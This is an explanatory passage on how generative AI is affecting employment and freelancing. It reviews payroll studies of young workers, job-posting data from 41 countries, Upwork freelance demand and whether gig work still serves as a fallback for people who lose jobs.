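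Freelance demand could move in the opposite direction to employment. A marketing director who has to cut costs may stop hiring freelancers and give their work to her own staff, who can now do it with ChatGPT. That would reduce freelance demand while protecting her employees' jobs. Another director might hire freelancers by the project instead of recruiting juniors, so freelance demand would rise as employment fell.

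### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known employment evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up and divided them into five groups.

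The employment records show no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

This means that young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. Roughly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. For every 1,000 young workers at the start, employment in the more exposed jobs fell from about 570 to about 507, while employment in the less exposed jobs rose from about 430 to 473, a net loss of 20 jobs.

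The losses came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those barely exposed. Base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to complement their work.

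#### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive, and education is the main reason for caution. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. After further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, the gap was 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

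New graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

The exposed and unexposed occupations had also moved apart during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, but they had returned to roughly their earlier positions by November 2022. The gap has kept widening since then, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later. Interest rates peaked long before this latest increase, so they are a poor explanation for it.

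The gap may not be the same size nationwide. ADP's sample has few firms with under ten employees and too many people in exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the researchers' paper, traces this discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration.

Economists disagree about whether juniors have suffered more than other workers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies from the United States and Sweden that found declines among young workers in exposed jobs, but also work by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD that found either no distinct decline in junior hiring or no rise in unemployment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's finding that junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations had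 fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. That decline began more than six months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started it.

### AI adopters in 41 countries

Exposure scores show what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular firm uses it. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to identify the firms that do, using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They counted a company as an adopter when its job postings involved using generative AI.

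A firm that is growing fast may both adopt AI and hire more people, which would make AI appear to increase employment. Chandar and Klein Teeselink therefore compared adopters' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies, before and after adoption. A head office in Munich is unlikely to adopt AI because of local conditions at its subsidiary in Brazil. But the subsidiary could still differ from its comparison group if the whole company was doing well.

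Their model divides the resulting change in demand for each group of workers into two parts:

change in demand = firm-wide productivity effect + change in the group's task content

The productivity effect comes from AI making the whole firm more efficient, which can raise its demand for workers of every kind. The task content effect is specific to a group of workers, and is negative if AI takes over more of the group's tasks than it adds. Suppose an affiliate has 40 juniors and 60 seniors, and the productivity effect is 4% for both. If task content falls by 4% for juniors and rises by 6% for seniors, the affiliate still has 40 juniors but has 66 seniors. The junior share falls from 40% to about 38% without any loss of junior jobs.

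The researchers found a similar pattern at adopters' affiliates, where the junior share of the workforce fell, mainly because senior employment grew. Senior workers also shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, while juniors may have shifted away from them. The evidence for gains in productivity and total employment was weaker, and both effects appeared modest.

The study probably misses some adopters. A firm whose staff all use ChatGPT, but whose advertisements never mention it, would count as a non-adopter. Such mistakes make adopters and non-adopters look more alike, so the true effects may be larger.

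The American data show a larger fall, of 11%, but only in exposed occupations. Across all occupations at the ADP firms, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40. In both studies, young or junior workers fell behind mostly because employment of other workers grew. Chandar worked on both studies, but their data and methods differ enough to make their agreement informative.

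### Comparing employees and freelancers

| | Freelancers | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| All work | Upwork postings fell 27% in nine months | Employment at the ADP firms grew about 6% in three and a half years |
| Work that AI can replace | Fell within months of ChatGPT's release | Fell mainly for young workers |
| Work that AI complements | Grew in some fields, such as chatbots | Flat or rising, especially for experienced workers |
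| Beginners | Fewer entry-level postings | Fewer hires in exposed occupations |
| Experienced workers | Probably lost some of their advantage | No comparable loss |
| Pay | Average earnings per contract fell in some AI work | Base pay changed little |

In both freelancing and wider employment, demand is weaker for work that AI can replace, while some of the work it complements is growing. Beginners have fewer openings in both, although the Upwork evidence for spring 2026 is mixed.

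The findings for freelancers and employees differ most for experienced workers. Hui and colleagues found that a strong record did not protect freelance writers and may have made their losses worse. In the ADP data, experienced employees in occupations exposed to AI did about as well as those in other occupations.

Firm-specific knowledge could explain this. A senior employee knows how the company works and can tell when an AI's answer won't suit it, while a client who hires an experienced freelancer for one article mainly gets a better article. If ChatGPT narrows the difference in quality between articles, it reduces the value of the freelancer's experience much more than the value of the employee's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found faster employment growth for experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, which fits this explanation.

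But experience also means different things in the two sets of data. A 24-year-old with 200 completed contracts is experienced on Upwork but would count as a young worker in ADP's data. Researchers would need freelancers' ages to find out how much of the difference is real.

Freelancers negotiate a new price for each project, while firms rarely cut the salaries of people they already employ. If demand for a skill falls, freelancers' prices will probably fall before employees' salaries do.

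Freelancing seems to have reacted faster than employment. By autumn 2023, postings for the most replaceable freelance work had fallen by roughly a fifth to a quarter relative to other work. The employment gap for young American employees had reached only 15% by July 2025. Part of the delay arises because postings measure new demand, while employment includes everyone hired in earlier years and so falls more slowly when hiring drops. Freelance postings are therefore a more plausible early signal of junior hiring than of total employment, and a poor signal of what will happen to experienced staff.

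A more direct test would rank occupations by how much freelance demand fell in 2023, then check whether that ranking predicts where firms hired fewer young people over the next three years. If it does not, AI may be affecting the two markets differently.

### Freelancing as a fallback

People who can't find a job often turn to gig work, and O'Connor argues that automation is now taking that option away. She cites a 2023 World Bank report that estimated there were 154 million to 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's workforce. The report described such work as a cushion against lost income and a substitute for unemployment insurance. In China, where construction has slumped and factories have automated, the number of people delivering food or driving for ride-hailing apps rose by 10 million in two years, to 53 million in 2025.

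O'Connor expects official statistics to miss much of the damage. Gig workers have no employer to dismiss them, so they lose work gradually, through fewer tasks and lower income. This lack of an employer lets freelance markets react quickly to AI, but it also makes the losses hard to see. The World Bank's upper estimate of the number of gig workers is almost three times its lower one, which suggests how little anyone knows about them even in normal times.

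Her evidence that gig work has been a fallback is stronger than her evidence that it is failing as one. She acknowledges that data on how driverless taxis affect drivers are scarce, and relies on a study by Gridwise, an app for drivers. The study found that drivers' pay per trip had fallen relative to the national average in American cities with driverless cars. For online freelancing, the fall in entry-level postings is more worrying, because people who have just lost a job usually arrive on Upwork without ratings or past contracts, however skilled they are, and have to pay to apply.

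O'Connor also notes that new platforms are appearing, such as Mercor, which pays lawyers, journalists and bankers to help train AI models. But a laid-off copywriter may not qualify for that work, and the people who do may be helping to automate their own professions.

Upwork's *Future Workforce Index* seems to contradict her. Freelancers made up 38% of skilled American knowledge workers in spring 2026, up from 28% a year earlier. In the same survey, 58% of full-time employees said they were considering freelancing, up from 36%. Upwork attributes this to people wanting more control over their work, though fear of losing their jobs would also lead them to consider freelancing.

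The 38% is a share of skilled workers above the administrative level who earned more than a minimum amount, not of all American workers. It comes from an Upwork survey of 2,400 people. The survey's criteria exclude most drivers and couriers, and many beginners. They could also exclude a translator whose income collapsed when her clients switched to ChatGPT, in which case she wouldn't be counted as a freelancer who couldn't find work.

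That exclusion doesn't explain the rise, because removing struggling freelancers would lower the share. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the margin of error was about two points. But the result depends heavily on who counts as a freelancer. An accountant with a full-time job who does one weekend project a year could raise the share as much as someone who lives on freelance work, and Upwork's release doesn't separate the two.

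Even if the increase is real, it shows that more people are freelancing, not that there is enough work for them. If the number of skilled workers stayed about the same, the number who freelance grew by more than a third in a year, while postings on Upwork were falling. Many of the new freelancers may have found clients elsewhere. But freelancing would also rise if more people needed a fallback, and they would then be competing for fewer jobs. To test O'Connor's argument, researchers would have to follow people after they lost their jobs, including those who tried freelancing and earned almost nothing.
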